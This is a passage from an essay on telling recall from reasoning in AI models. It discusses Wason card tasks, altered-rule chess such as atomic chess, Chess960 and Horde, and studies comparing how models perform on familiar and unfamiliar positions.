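The hardest question was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. They usually do better when the same problem is about something familiar, such as checking who is old enough to drink. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules, but the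 large ones outscored people overall and were less likely to pick the two cards named in the rule.

If people slow down too, a drop in a model's score can't by itself show that the model doesn't reason. But the resemblance is only modest evidence that it does. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human errors from their training text. Alternatively, people and models may both rely on beliefs because beliefs usually give the right answer.

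A better comparison is how well people and models recover when their expectations fail. Skilled players did well in the *Mars* worlds after five games of practice, while GPT-4 agents with the same number of learning games remained far behind. Models sometimes do better when they have more time to think. One strong model depended heavily on the content of the card problem, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it became fairly accurate on arbitrary and nonsense versions, especially if the prompt demonstrated the kind of reasoning required.

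### When the altered rule is already familiar

Success under altered rules can also mislead, because many of those rules already exist elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' chess setup with swapped knights and bishops is one of the starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Their version of Python counts from 1, as the programming languages MATLAB and R do, and one of their guitar tunings, drop-D, is popular. Wu and colleagues say they weren't looking for rules absent from the training data, and they included both common and rare variants to see how much familiarity matters.

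Atomic chess is another known variant, and half of Co and Konuganti's positions came from real atomic games on Lichess. A model that played it well might have learned from such games instead of working from the rule in the prompt, so a success would be weaker evidence of reasoning. But the models played it much worse than ordinary chess. Exposure should have helped them, so their failure is stronger evidence than it would be in an unfamiliar variant.

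Co and Konuganti found that performance collapsed without the written rule, but the interpretation depends on whether the prompt still named the game. If it did, the models needed the rule because their memory of atomic chess wasn't enough. If it didn't, they had no reason to think that captures cause explosions and would have played ordinary chess. Testing the name alone, the rule alone, both and neither would distinguish these explanations. The score with only the name would measure how much a model already knows about the variant.

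A newly invented rule would be a cleaner test, such as one where a capture destroys only the pieces next to it in the same row. This rule is as short to describe as the one for atomic chess, but few if any recorded games would follow it. If a model played atomic chess well and this variant badly on positions of similar difficulty, its success in atomic chess would look much more like recall.

### Old rules on new boards

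Outside researchers usually can't tell what data a commercial model was trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own model. It uses the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, but it isn't a language model. Its input is a coded description of the board, and its output is a move. They trained it to imitate the choices of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in about 528 million positions. Before training, they removed around 2.5 million boards with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, so they know the model never trained on them.

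| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Some of the boards in the last row have 15 white knights. The model could not have found legal moves there by recalling stored positions, so it must have learned something general about how pieces move. Its ability to choose a good move carried over much less well. The last column exaggerates the difference, because there are several good moves at the start of a game and Stockfish's choice is only one of them.

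Full games avoid that problem. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture them all. Even in Horde, about 96% of its moves were legal.

Against opponents on Lichess, most of the decline in Chess960 disappeared. The model's rating was higher than those of 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings, while Stockfish searches for the best move the same way whatever the setup. A player can therefore seem more dependent on recall against Stockfish than against people.

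None of these tests changes how a piece moves, and there was no way to tell the model that Horde has a different goal. The tests measure how well the model applies old rules to new boards, which is easier than following a new rule. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 conference version of the study, describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

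### Chess positions from familiar to strange

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, tested language models under ordinary chess rules and varied only how familiar the position was. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds: common openings, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million master games; unusual openings, which came from random legal moves and didn't appear in the database; and scrambled boards, on which a program placed ten pieces per side at random.

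The researchers measured each move's loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the loss was 4.75 times as high in unusual openings as in common ones, and 7.79 times as high on scrambled boards. Excluding illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per move in common openings, about a quarter as much as a player choosing legal moves at random, but it did no better than the random player on scrambled boards. With moderate reasoning, its loss including illegal moves fell to 12 centipawns per move in common openings and 299 on scrambled boards.

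Pleiss and colleagues can't rule out that some scrambled boards were in the training data, but they point out that this would only have helped the models. They conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies what the models already know, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

GPT-5's average loss was 299 per move with a standard deviation of 428, so it may have played many reasonable moves and a minority of disastrous ones. For example, if 30% of moves lost 1,000 and the other 70% were perfect, the average would be about 300 and the standard deviation about 458. That pattern would differ from the paper's description of a loss of 299 as a game-losing mistake on every move.

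The paper's finding that reasoning brings less benefit per token on unfamiliar boards also depends on how benefit is measured. The reported improvements are 339% in common openings and 192% on scrambled boards. These percentages must be relative to the loss that remained, since no loss can fall by more than 100% of its original value. This implies that the loss fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns in common openings and from about 870 to 299 on scrambled boards, where GPT-5 used roughly five times as many tokens. Each thousand tokens therefore reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in common openings and 34 on scrambled boards. By this measure, reasoning helped more where memory was least useful, though there was also far more room for improvement.

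Besides being less familiar than openings, scrambled boards are chaotic, and finding a good move depends heavily on exact calculation. Pleiss and colleagues chose them partly for this reason. They divide a model's loss by the random player's loss, which adjusts for how bad a typical mistake is but not for how many moves ahead a player has to look. Results from human players of known strength on the same boards would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of harder calculation. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

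### Two alternatives or a matter of degree

Pleiss and colleagues treat recall and reasoning as two kinds of intelligence, which they call crystallized and fluid. There is a good case for separating them, because a changed rule can make a remembered move and a calculated move disagree. In atomic chess, both moves sometimes appear in the same written answer, where one is right but the model chooses the other. Describing the model as "somewhat reasoning" would miss this.

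Their experiment can't show which process produced a given move, though. They define intelligence by performance, regardless of process, and apply the labels to types of position. A model might find a good move on a scrambled board by remembering a tactical pattern, or play a bad move in a common opening because it miscalculated.

Lampinen and colleagues take the opposite view, that abstract reasoning may be a "graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models. This fits the human results, since people who can follow an argument about one subject may fail to follow an argument of the same form about another. It also fits the chess transformer's results, since its ability to choose legal moves carried over to strange boards far better than its strategy did.

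Average accuracy can decline gradually even if the underlying ability doesn't. A model that gets 60% of altered cases right might apply the new rule perfectly in those cases and fall back on the old one in the rest. Or it might apply the new rule unreliably in every case, which should make its errors more varied.

The two views are easier to reconcile if they are about different questions. In a single choice, recall and reasoning can be alternatives, because they lead to different actions and the model can take only one. Across all of a model's abilities, they differ in how wide a range of cases they cover. The child who carries at 9 has a method that covers every sum in one base. The chess transformer's knowledge of how pieces move covers almost any board, while its strategy covers a much narrower set. A drop in score after a rule change shows that the model has met cases one of its methods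 doesn't cover, and the kind of errors it makes there show whether it has fallen back on an old habit.
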